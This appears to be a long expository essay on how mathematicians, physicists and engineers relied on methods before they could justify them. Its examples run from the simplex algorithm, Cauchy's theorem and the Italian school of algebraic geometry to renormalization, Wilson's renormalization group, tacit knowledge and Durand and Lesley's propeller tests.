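In the late 1940s the French mathematician Laurent Schwartz defined the delta function as a distribution, a rule that assigns a number to every smooth test function f. The delta distribution assigns f(0). A distribution does not need a value at each point, and it can be differentiated where an ordinary function cannot. For example, the derivative of a voltage that jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0 is the delta distribution.

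Schwartz's theory did not justify everything physicists wanted to do. It does not define the square of δ, and such products are one source of the infinities in quantum field theory.

### The simplex algorithm

Mathematicians could prove that the simplex algorithm's answers were right, but they could not explain why it found them so quickly. George Dantzig devised it in 1947 for linear programming, which means finding the largest value of a quantity such as profit within limits on things such as labour and materials. For example, the profit might be 3x + 2y, where x and y are not negative, x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3. The allowed points form a four-sided figure, and the best value is at a corner. The algorithm starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it can go from (0, 0), where the profit is 0, to (3, 0), where it is 9, and then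 to (3, 1), where it is 11.

It also provides a way to check the result, which someone who distrusts the algorithm can use without knowing how it works. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no allowed point can do better.

Industrial problems can have thousands of variables and far too many corners to list. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) dates the method's first use to early 1948 and reports that the number of steps in practice has always grown roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published examples shaped like squashed cubes, on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a problem with 50 variables would take about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. Researchers later found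 similar examples for almost every major version of the algorithm.

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s calculated the average number of steps on random problems instead. The averages were much better, but real problems have recognisable structure that random ones lack. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) combined the two approaches by taking the worst possible problem, adding a little random noise to its numbers, and calculating the expected number of steps. That number grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than exponentially. The usual interpretation is that bad examples depend on very precise numbers, and real data is seldom that precise.

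The first bound was still enormous. For n limits, d variables and noise of size σ, it was proportional to

σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶

With ten limits, the last factor alone is 10⁸⁶. Bach and Huiberts proved a bound proportional to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) for a new version of the algorithm that chooses part of its route at random. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies the earlier bound by 10⁶⁰ and the new one by 10. They also showed that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

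The explanation is still partial. The new bound grows faster than the number of steps people see in practice, and it applies to a specially designed version of the algorithm. Real problems also consist mostly of zeros, which random noise would make nonzero. People used the algorithm anyway because they could easily tell when a run was slow, and a finished run comes with a proof that its answer is right.

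### Cauchy's false theorem

Cauchy did as much as anyone to make calculus rigorous, but his 1821 textbook, the *Cours d'analyse*, contains a famous mistake. He claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions with no jumps) add up to a definite total at every point, the total is also continuous.

The argument sounds convincing. It splits the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. The first n terms add up to a continuous function, and the remainder is as small as you like if n is large enough, so the total must also be continuous.

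In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel replied that the theorem had exceptions. His example was

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − (sin 4x)/4 + …

Every term is continuous, but the sum jumps by π at x = π. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π from below. At π itself every term is zero, and just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2.

Cauchy's argument fails because the number of terms needed depends on x. At x = π − 0.01 the full sum is about 1.57, but the first ten terms add up to only about 0.1. At x = π − 0.001 it takes a hundred terms to reach 0.1. However many terms are added, the remainder is still large at points close enough to π. The theorem becomes true if the same number of terms is good enough for every x, a condition now called uniform convergence.

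*A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts that Cauchy said nothing about the theorem for decades, then published a modified version in 1853. He required the series to converge "always" and discussed an example similar to Abel's, without naming Abel. Historians still argue about whether the original theorem was false. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) says this depends on whether Cauchy already meant the series to converge at points infinitely close to one another as well as at ordinary ones. If he did, Abel's example doesn't count against him. The 1821 wording does not clearly include this condition, and Abel, an expert reader, did not find it there. Even if the theorem was true as Cauchy meant it, he stated it too vaguely for experts to tell what it claimed.

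### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations define. From the 1890s, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and, slightly later, Francesco Severi led an Italian school that classified algebraic surfaces, the two-dimensional shapes of this kind. The classification was one of the great achievements of the period, although many of the proofs fell far short of modern standards of rigor.

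Castelnuovo described the method he and Enriques used as similar to experimental science. They imagined many example surfaces and sorted them into well-behaved and badly behaved ones. They then guessed at properties that both groups might share, tested the guesses on new examples, and looked for a proof last. Castelnuovo carefully distinguished what he had proved from what he was assuming, while Enriques relied more on what he could "see". *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) retells a story by Enriques's student Fabio Conforto, who could not see why a statement was true after the two of them had tried and failed to prove it. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto were claiming not to see the dog.

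Intuition worked well for a time, but false results accumulated, especially in Severi's later work. In 1934 he claimed that a certain way of sorting collections of points on a surface always gives a space of finitely many dimensions, but David Mumford showed in 1968 that for many surfaces the space has infinitely many. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are sharp points like the tip of a cone, but Wolf Barth later constructed one with 65. Severi did not accept that his arguments were inadequate, and by about 1950 outsiders found it hard to know which of the school's results to trust.

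De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the errors went unnoticed because readers could not check the published arguments step by step. Geometers in France rebuilt the subject on firmer foundations between the 1940s and the 1960s. Mumford then used the new methods to recover much of what Enriques had done, and the classification of surfaces survived.

### Which methods had independent checks

The methods that did little harm were ones whose answers people could check another way, so users had a good chance of noticing when a method failed. Berkeley could compare a tangent from calculus with one from Apollonius. An engineer could measure the current that Heaviside's method predicted, and a planner can verify a simplex answer by adding up inequalities.

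Such checks covered only the cases people tried. The long success of calculus with smooth curves was poor evidence about infinite sums of functions, where Cauchy went wrong. His theorem was also harder to check than a single calculation, because it covered infinitely many series and no number of examples could confirm it. Abel disproved it with one counterexample, a sum of sines.

A single surface with more than 52 nodes could also have refuted Severi's claim, but constructing one was a research problem in itself. Nobody could check the theory against laboratory measurements or data from nature. The Italians tested their guesses on examples, but they often worked out the examples by the same intuition that had produced the guesses, so the tests may have repeated the same mistakes. Detailed proofs would have given other mathematicians an independent way to check the guesses.

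### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal, and Thurston's reply

By the early 1990s, physicists such as Edward Witten were producing striking mathematical claims without proofs, and some mathematicians wanted to work in the same way. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, worried that this would repeat the collapse of the Italian school of algebraic geometry. They compared proof to experiment in physics, because both test speculation. Physics has separate communities of theorists and experimenters, and Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematics could divide its work similarly if everyone was honest about whether they were speculating or proving.

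They proposed that authors who have not proved a result should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally put a warning in the title. They also proposed that whoever supplies the proof should get a major share of the credit, and that journals should publish announcements of results only as summaries of full papers they have already accepted.

Mathematicians seldom get much credit for proving what someone else has already claimed. Jaffe and Quinn said that this could create a "dead area" that rigorous workers avoid. A premature claim had delayed Jaffe's own work. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result that he and his colleagues were trying to prove. Jaffe's group resumed work two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

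Jaffe and Quinn also criticised William Thurston, a leading American geometer, for announcing a theorem about the possible geometries of a large class of three-dimensional spaces but never fully publishing the proof. They said his claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many researchers.

Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. He said he had proved the theorem in full, checked it thoroughly, and tested it against independent information. The proof was hard to explain because few topologists then knew the geometry he was using. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and lectured widely.

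He also disagreed about why mathematics is reliable. In his experience, people are poor at checking a proof line by line but good at spotting weak ideas, and experts often know that a published theorem is wrong before anyone prints a correction. He thought that dividing mathematicians into speculators and provers would strengthen an unhealthy competition for credit, though he did not want lower standards of proof.

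*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was defending his own reputation. His description of how experts check one another fits a small field where everyone can ask the author, but the Italian school was such a field, and its errors lasted for decades. His best evidence is what happened when he published properly. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published proper proofs of the most important ones. Other mathematicians then left the subject because his papers were too hard to learn from and they expected him to solve the remaining problems first.

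The labels Jaffe and Quinn wanted would not have prevented that, because Thurston's theorems were true and he had proved them. Labels would have helped readers of Severi, who published guesses as theorems, but not Conforto, who already knew that Enriques had no proof and still could not see what Enriques saw.

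## Renormalization before the renormalization group

In the late 1940s, physicists began to rely on renormalization, a procedure that was harder to defend than infinitesimals or Heaviside's operators because it involved subtracting one infinite quantity from another. Its predictions matched experiments closely from the start, but nobody had a good account of why it worked until the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about how much that account explains.

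### Why the corrections were infinite

Quantum electrodynamics, or QED, is the theory of how electrons and other charged particles interact with light. Nobody can solve its equations exactly. Physicists start with electrons and light that do not affect each other, which they can solve, and then add the interaction as a series of corrections:

answer = A₀ + A₁α + A₂α² + A₃α³ + …

The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, measures how strongly electrons and light interact. If the coefficients A₁, A₂ and so on are moderate, each correction should be roughly a hundred times smaller than the one before.

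In the 1930s the first approximation usually worked well, but the corrections to it came out infinite. An electron can emit a photon, a particle of light, and reabsorb it, which changes the electron's energy. To calculate the change, physicists had to add up contributions from photons of every energy, with no upper limit. In a typical case the contribution at energy t is proportional to 1/t. Photons with energies between 1 and 10 units then contribute ln 10, or about 2.3, and each further tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount, so the total is infinite.

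Robert Oppenheimer calculated in 1930 that this effect should shift the colours of the light atoms emit by an infinite amount, which is plainly wrong. Delamotte's *A hint of renormalization* quotes Hans Bethe's 1947 remark that the shift came out infinite in every theory and "has therefore always been ignored".

The simplest way to get a finite answer is to stop adding at some high energy Λ, called a cutoff. In quantum theory high energies correspond to short distances, so a cutoff leaves out everything that happens below a certain distance. The difficulty, as Butterfield and Bouatta (2014) explain in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, is that if space is continuous and the theory holds at every distance, the cutoff is an arbitrary choice, and predictions should not depend on it.

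### The procedure in a toy model

Delamotte shows that renormalization can be explained without any quantum theory. Suppose that a theory has one adjustable constant, the bare coupling g₀, which sets the strength of an interaction. The theory predicts a measurable quantity F at energy x:

F(x) = g₀ + g₀² ln(Λ/x)

There are also terms in g₀³ and higher powers, which we ignore. The logarithm grows without limit as Λ increases. Renormalization removes it like this:

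1. Measure F at one energy, μ, and call the result g, the renormalized coupling. Then g = g₀ + g₀² ln(Λ/μ).
2. Solve for the bare coupling: g₀ = g − g² ln(Λ/μ). Replacing g₀² with g² changes only terms of order g³, which we are ignoring anyway.
3. Put this into the formula for F: F(x) = g − g² ln(Λ/μ) + g² ln(Λ/x).
4. Combine the logarithms: F(x) = g + g² ln(μ/x).

The result no longer depends on the cutoff Λ. If g is 0.1, the theory predicts that F at a tenth of the energy μ is 0.1 + 0.01 × 2.3, or 0.123. One measurement fixes g, and the theory then predicts F at every other energy.

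Rewriting a series in terms of a better variable is legitimate. James Fraser's *The Real Problem with Perturbative Quantum Field Theory* uses the example of ln(1 + x). Its usual series in powers of x fails for x = 2 because the terms keep growing. In terms of y = x/(x + 2), which is 0.5 when x is 2, the series becomes 2(y + y³/3 + y⁵/5 + …). The first three terms give 1.096, and the correct value is 1.099.

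But the toy calculation depends on several assumptions, the first being that one measurement is enough. It is enough here because ln(Λ/x) = ln Λ − ln x, so the part that grows with Λ does not depend on x and cancels in the subtraction. If the correction had been x ln Λ instead, subtracting its value at μ would leave (x − μ) ln Λ, which still grows without limit. Removing that would take another measurement and another constant. Physicists call a theory renormalizable if a finite number of measured constants removes the infinities from every term of the series.

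Step 2 also assumes that g² ln(Λ/μ) is small, but it isn't when the cutoff Λ is high. If g is 0.1 and Λ is a million times μ, the correction is 0.138, which is larger than g and makes g₀ negative. As Λ increases without limit, g₀ goes to minus infinity. Physicists reasoned that this was harmless because nobody can measure g₀. Delamotte writes that it was as if they had to make two compensating mistakes, which is close to what Berkeley said about calculus.

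Finally, letting Λ go to infinity in a formula with only two terms does not show that a complete theory without a cutoff exists.

### The Lamb shift and the electron's magnetism

In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford, at Columbia University, found that two energy levels of hydrogen differed slightly. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron had predicted they would be equal. The gap, now called the Lamb shift, corresponded to microwaves of about 1,000 megahertz.

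Bethe estimated the shift within weeks. He reasoned that a free electron also emits and reabsorbs photons, and that its measured mass must already include the energy this adds. He therefore subtracted the energy change for a free electron from the change for an electron in hydrogen. Both are infinite without a cutoff, but their difference grows only as a logarithm. Bethe set the cutoff at mc², the energy equivalent of the electron's mass, because he expected that a calculation that took relativity into account would give a finite result of about that size. For these levels his formula amounts to

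shift ≈ 136 MHz × ln(mc²/E)

where E, an average energy for the atom, is about 240 electronvolts. Since mc² is 511,000 electronvolts, the logarithm is about 7.65 and the shift is 1,040 megahertz. The modern measured value is about 1,058. The logarithm also made the guess about the cutoff fairly safe, since doubling the cutoff would have added only 94 megahertz.

Julian Schwinger soon calculated a correction to the strength of the electron's magnetism. Dirac's theory gave this strength, written g in the standard notation but unrelated to the coupling in the toy model, as exactly 2. Schwinger found that (g − 2)/2, called the anomaly, should be α/2π, or about 0.00116. Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley, also at Columbia, measured 0.00119, with an uncertainty of 0.00005. Later physicists calculated more terms:

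| Terms of the QED series included | Predicted anomaly |
|---|---|
| One (Schwinger) | 0.001161410 |
| Two | 0.001159637 |
| Three | 0.001159652 |

The measured anomaly, to the same number of digits, is 0.001159652.

The best measurement of the electron's magnetic moment uses a single electron in a trap made of electric and magnetic fields. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports an anomaly of 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The team did not compare its result with earlier measurements or with theory until it had finished. The team also repeated the measurement at several magnetic field strengths, and *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) describes the agreement between these measurements as a strong reason to trust the result.

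*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) compares this with a prediction of 0.00115965218023, with an uncertainty of 9 in the last two digits. The gap is 2.3 times the combined uncertainty, which would happen by chance about one time in fifty. But the prediction depends on α, which has to be measured in other experiments. In 2018 a value of α from caesium atoms put the prediction above the measurement instead of below it. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) attributes the conflict to a disagreement between two measurements of α rather than to the theory. Until physicists resolve that disagreement, they cannot use the full precision of either the measurement or the calculation.

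### Dirac, Feynman and Dyson

Some of the physicists who built quantum electrodynamics distrusted renormalization, and Dirac never accepted it. In a 1975 lecture he said that sensible mathematics involves neglecting a quantity because it is small, not because it is infinitely large and unwanted. Berkeley had been stricter, objecting even to dropping small quantities.

Richard Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize for this work with Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. Twenty years later, in his popular book *QED*, he called renormalization "a dippy process" and "hocus-pocus". He suspected it was not mathematically legitimate and pointed out that nobody had proved quantum electrodynamics consistent.

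Freeman Dyson's objection was more specific. In 1949 he had argued that renormalization removes the infinities from every term of the series. In 1952 he argued that these finite terms do not add up to a finite total. A power series that converges for some positive value of α must also converge for small negative values. If α were negative, like charges would attract and opposite charges would repel. Empty space could then produce a large number N of electrons and the same number of positrons, their positively charged counterparts, and the electrons could gather in one place and the positrons in another. Creating the particles takes energy proportional to N, but the attraction within each group releases energy roughly proportional to N², so for large enough N, the attraction releases more energy than creating the particles takes. Empty space would therefore be unstable, and the theory could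 not give sensible finite answers. So the series should not converge for any negative α, and therefore not for any positive α either.

Dyson's argument is not a proof, but Fraser reports that later work supports it. A divergent series can still give excellent answers if you stop early. For example, take

1 − g + 2g² − 6g³ + 24g⁴ − …

in which the nth term is n! gⁿ with alternating signs. At g = 0.1 the terms shrink until about the tenth and then grow, and the twenty-fifth is larger than 1. The series comes from an integral whose exact value is 0.9156, and stopping at 24g⁴ gives 0.9164. If the QED series behaves similarly, its terms should not start growing until somewhere around the 137th, and physicists have calculated only five. Dyson's argument therefore doesn't cast doubt on the predictions so far, but it does mean that nobody can define QED as the sum of its series.

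### Wilson's method

In a series of papers that began in 1971, Kenneth Wilson changed how physicists thought about the cutoff. He was working partly on magnets, which lose their magnetism above a critical temperature. Near that temperature, atoms fluctuate together in patches of every size, from neighbouring pairs to regions millions of atoms wide. A magnet has a natural cutoff, because nothing in it can vary over distances shorter than the spacing between atoms.

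Wilson lowered the cutoff in steps instead of raising it to infinity. At each step he removed the highest remaining energies and adjusted the couplings so that the predictions for lower energies stayed the same. *Renormalization group and bound states* (2008) works through a simple model in which each state's energy is a fixed multiple, say two, of the previous one's. Any two states interact with a strength proportional to g and to the square root of the product of their energies. Removing the top state leaves an interaction of exactly the same form. If the top energy is much higher than the energies of interest, the only change is that g becomes g/(1 − g), which lowers 1/g by 1.

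Suppose g starts at 0.05, so 1/g is 20. After ten steps, the cutoff is about a thousand times lower, 1/g is 10 and g is 0.1. Someone who studied only the low energies could measure g as 0.1 and make correct predictions without knowing about the removed states.

Physicists say that a coupling "flows" or "runs" as the scale changes. The flow equation of the toy model follows from a simple requirement. The renormalized formula was

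F(x) = g + g² ln(μ/x)

and μ is just the energy at which someone decided to measure g. F cannot depend on that decision, so if μ changes, g has to change to compensate. Differentiating with respect to ln μ while holding x fixed gives

0 = dg/d(ln μ) + g² + 2g ln(μ/x) dg/d(ln μ)

The first two terms show that dg/d(ln μ) is of order g², so the last term is of order g³ and we drop it, as before. This leaves

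dg/d(ln μ) = −g²

with the solution

1/g(μ′) = 1/g(μ) + ln(μ′/μ)

This is the pattern in the stepwise model, where 1/g changes by the same amount each time the energy changes by a fixed factor. It also corrects step 2 of the earlier calculation. The bare coupling is the coupling at the cutoff energy, since F(Λ) = g₀. With g = 0.1 and Λ a million times μ, 1/g₀ is 10 + 13.8, so g₀ is 0.042 instead of −0.038. As the cutoff rises, g₀ now falls slowly towards zero. The infinity came from applying an approximation over one enormous jump in energy, whereas the flow equation applies it over many tiny steps, each needing only a small correction.

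Physicists had derived equations of this kind in the 1950s, and *Evolution of the Bogoluibov Renormalization Group* derives the field theory version from the same requirement that F not depend on μ. Wilson added a physical picture of what the equations describe.

In QED the sign is opposite, so the interaction gets stronger at high energies. Pairs of short-lived charged particles around an electron partly screen its charge, and a more energetic probe gets past more of this screening. Physicists have measured α rising from 1/137 to about 1/128 at the energies of large particle colliders. The theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has the same sign as the toy model, so its interaction weakens as the energy rises.

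### Why short distances matter so little

Wilson's picture also suggested why physicists could calculate without knowing what happens at very short distances. Suppose that unknown physics begins below a distance d, and an experiment probes a much longer distance L. The unknown physics may add any number of interactions to the theory. According to Butterfield and Bouatta, an interaction whose coupling has units of length to the power D contributes roughly in proportion to

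(d/L)^D

If D is 2 and L is a thousand times d, the contribution at distance L is about a millionth of what it would be at distance d. Interactions with D greater than zero are the non-renormalizable ones, by a criterion that goes back to Dyson. When D is zero, as in QED, the power law gives no suppression, and the coupling changes slowly, as the logarithm of distance.

Unknown physics therefore affects long-distance predictions mainly by changing the values of the few couplings that do not shrink. Physicists don't have to calculate those values because they can measure them. In QED, the values are the electron's charge and mass. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski analysed the flow for a simple kind of field and showed that, within limits, theories with infinitely many possible interactions end up very close to theories with only three adjustable constants. Delamotte compares this to the central limit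 theorem, which says that the total of many independent random numbers follows a bell curve whose shape depends only on their averages and spreads.

On this view, the cutoff marks the energy above which the theory stops being reliable, and physicists don't have to remove it. They call a theory meant for use only below some energy an effective field theory.

### Whether this explains the earlier success

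Physicists still had to explain why the old method of subtracting infinities gave the right numbers, and why the theories that describe nature turned out to be renormalizable when most theories anyone could write down are not.

Butterfield and Bouatta write that from about 1950 to 1970, physicists rejected non-renormalizable theories, and it seemed very lucky that the renormalizable ones matched experiments. The renormalization group flow makes this unsurprising, because whatever the physics at very high energies, the interactions that are easy to see at low energies should be the renormalizable ones. They admit that the explanation depends on assumptions about the high-energy theory and does not remove all the infinities.

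Fraser is more concerned with the procedure. He thinks philosophers have worried too much about its lack of rigour, because physicists were calculating approximate values rather than trying to construct a complete theory. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, so we can use zero as an approximation for a huge sphere without believing in an infinite one. Similarly, physicists could let Λ go to infinity in a formula without having a theory with no cutoff. But this doesn't explain why the approximations were so good. Fraser calls this the justification problem, and he thinks the renormalization group probably supplies much of the answer. It shows that low-energy results depend very weakly on the cutoff, so the terms that blow up come from the way physicists set up the approximation, and removing them is reasonable. He adds that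 working this out in detail is still a substantial project.

Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that the way physicists use effective theories supports a refined form of scientific realism, the view that successful theories get something right about the world. Many philosophers had refused to interpret these theories because they are not exact at every distance. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, emphasises that effective theories have built-in limits, and presents these limits as a challenge to what realists may conclude from such theories.

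In *A Problem of Scale*, Laura Ruetsche doubts the explanation of renormalizability. To compare couplings with different units, physicists multiply each by a power of the cutoff that cancels its units. When they lower the cutoff, this factor shrinks for every non-renormalizable interaction, even if the original coupling stays the same. Ruetsche objects that a power of a fixed energy would cancel the units just as well and would not shrink. Much of the suppression of non-renormalizable interactions therefore seems to come from a choice physicists made for convenience.

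This is a good objection to the textbook derivation, but it does less damage to the conclusion. An experiment at energy E detects the coupling multiplied by a power of E, and this product is small at low energies in any units. This requires the coupling to be of ordinary size at the energy where the new physics begins, which the flow does not guarantee.

Ruetsche also argues that the explanation "explains too much", because some useful effective theories are not renormalizable. Her examples include Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. The power law works well here. Fermi's coupling has D = 2, and at a million electronvolts, a typical energy for beta decay, the interaction's strength is about one part in 10¹¹. Physicists can still detect it because no stronger interaction causes the same decays. But the example refutes the claim that only renormalizable interactions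 matter at low energies. It also shows that physicists before Wilson were wrong to require every useful theory to be renormalizable, even though this rule helped them find successful theories of the weak and strong forces.

In an earlier paper, *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), Ruetsche argued that the sceptic's doubts only "retreat a level". The flow shows that low-energy predictions are insensitive to unknown physics within a certain space of possible theories, but nobody can rule out a future theory that lies outside that space. The measured agreement for the electron would still stand, because any future theory would have to reproduce it.

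### What nobody has proved in four dimensions

Mathematicians have rigorously constructed interacting quantum field theories in two and three spacetime dimensions, but not any of the theories that describe particles in our four-dimensional world. Butterfield's *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) calls this combination of mathematical gaps and "supreme empirical success" an odd situation.

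QED may not exist at all as a theory without a cutoff. In January 1988, a few weeks before he died, Feynman gave a formula in his last course of lectures, published as *Feynman Lectures on the Strong Interactions* (2020), that relates the observed charge e to the bare charge e₀:

1/e² = 1/e₀² + (1/3π) ln(Λ²/m²)

Here m is the electron's mass, expressed as an energy, and e² is about 1/137. If e stays fixed while Λ rises, 1/e₀² falls to zero when Λ is about 10²⁸⁰ times m, which makes the bare charge e₀ infinite. If e₀ instead stays finite as Λ goes to infinity, the observed charge e falls to zero and nothing interacts. The formula is an approximation that fails when e₀ is large, so this result suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. It also has no practical consequences, because physicists expect gravity to change the theory at around 10²² times m.

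Firmer results exist for a simpler model called φ⁴ theory, which has one field that interacts with itself. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that, in four dimensions, a large class of versions defined on a grid of points become free (non-interacting) theories as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. *Could four-dimensional φ⁴ theory exist beyond the usual triviality arguments?*, a preprint from October 2026, points out that such results cover only specified classes of grid models. It conjectures that an interacting version exists and suggests ways to look for one, but does not construct one.

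The prospects look better for Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that describes the strong force, because its interaction weakens at short distances. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. *Formalization of QFT* (March 2026) describes the problem as unsolved and reports that even the three-dimensional version is open.

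Two recent preprints claim to have solved the problem or come close. Jacobsen (2025), in *A Constructive Proof of Existence and Mass Gap for Pure SU(3) Yang–Mills*, claims a complete proof for the version that describes the strong force. *Reflection-Positive Construction of a Four-Dimensional SU(N) Yang-Mills Theory with Mass Gap* (June 2026) claims to assemble all the ingredients of a construction for a family of such theories. The status report, which appeared ten months after Jacobsen's preprint, still treated the problem as open. The Clay Institute's rules require a solution to be published and then to survive at least two years of scrutiny, so neither claim could have qualified for the prize by October 2026.

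## Engineering know-how as a kind of knowledge

Many skilled makers can't write down their methods fully enough for a stranger to repeat them, as physicists could with renormalized calculations. A bow maker or a steelworker may do good work for decades but give the wrong reason, or none, for much of what he does. If his skill still counts as knowledge, the early users of unexplained technologies were less ignorant than they look. How much that helps the argument from precedent depends on what such knowledge can be used for.

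### Ryle and the intellectualists

The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true. No set of facts, he had written earlier, would make a stupid player clever if only someone told him them. His opponents, called intellectualists, think that know-how is itself knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of Ryle's best-known objection, which runs roughly like this:

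1. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires thinking about some relevant fact first.
2. Thinking about a fact is also something people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To do it intelligently, a person would have to think about another fact first, and so on.
4. Nobody could ever begin.

Most intellectualists reject step 1. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and she uses that knowledge without thinking about it.

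Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. The obvious objection is that a non-swimmer could learn this fact from an instructor who points to a swimmer and truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim," and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that a swimmer knows the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which the non-swimmer lacks. Critics find this idea obscure and suspect that it assumes the know-how it should explain. Carlotta Pavese, a defender, compares a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

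For engineering, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the swimmer knows something that can't be learned just from the instructor's sentence. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a steelworker's know-how is only the knowledge that this is a way to make steel, which doesn't include why it works. People can also explain how to do something they can't do. Stanley and Williamson describe a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt and can teach it, but can't do it herself.

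### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge that people cannot put into words tacit knowledge. In his phrase, "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a cyclist, who stays upright by steering towards the side on which he is falling. For a bicycle leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed v, the radius of the curve that balances it is

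r = v²/(g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at twice the speed it is four times as large. Few cyclists know this formula, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

People use "tacit" both for knowledge that nobody can write down and for knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Better manuals would help only with the second kind.

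### Durand and Lesley's propellers

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford who turned to history, was more interested in knowledge that engineers can write down but do not get from science. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) distinguished scientists from engineers by their goals. Scientists want knowledge, while engineers want to design, build and operate things and need whatever knowledge helps them do it. The central example in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* is a long series of propeller tests.

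A propeller is a twisted, rotating wing. In 1916 designers could calculate its performance by treating each strip of the blade as a small wing, but the results were not reliable enough for choosing a propeller. William Durand and Everett Lesley instead measured the performance of 125 propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, using a small wind tunnel they built under a $4,000 government contract (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

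Vincenti called their method parameter variation, which means systematically changing the features of a device, or the conditions it works in, and measuring the result each time. Writers often describe this as changing one thing at a time. In fact, as Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, explains, the first 48 models covered every combination of five features:

- three pitch ratios: 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Pitch is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood, and the ratio divides this by the diameter;
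- the same pitch along the whole blade, or a varying one;
- a narrow or a wide blade;
- a nearly straight or a curved, tapering outline;
- a flat or a hollowed driving face.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 48, models. For each two-way choice, such as blade width, the models formed 24 pairs that differed only in that choice. An engineer could therefore see what effect a wider blade had and whether the effect was the same at every pitch.

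The models were three feet across. To apply the results to full-size propellers, Durand used the ratio V/ND, where V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. It measures how many diameters the aircraft advances in each turn. He then assumed that the thrust T follows the rule

T = CρV²D²

where ρ is the density of the air and C depends only on the propeller's shape and on V/ND. He made the same assumption when he ran four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, to find out whether a three-foot model was too big for the tunnel's 5.5-foot stream of air. The values of C came out substantially the same for all four, so he judged that it was not.

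Durand gives an example. An eight-foot propeller with the shape of model 1 turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles an hour (105.6 feet a second), 3,000 feet up. V/ND is 0.66, and the chart for model 1 gives C as 0.00685 in his units. The thrust is

0.00685 × 0.071 × 105.6² × 8² ≈ 347 pounds

A similar calculation for the turning force shows that 74 per cent of the engine's power goes into moving the aircraft. The designer doesn't need a theory of how air flows around a blade, but does need the scaling rule, which is a small piece of theory.

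### Reading between the measurements

Suppose that a designer wants a pitch ratio of 0.8, which Durand did not test. He can take the value halfway between those for 0.7 and 0.9. If performance changes smoothly with pitch, the error is at most

h²M/8

where h is the gap between the two measurements and M is the largest second derivative of the curve, a measure of how sharply it bends. If he instead continues the straight line to 1.1, one gap beyond the last measurement, the limit on the error becomes h²M, eight times as large. He also has to assume that the curve bends no more sharply out there, where nobody has measured it. Three pitch ratios are enough for a rough idea of the bend. For the features with only two versions, the data provide no such check.

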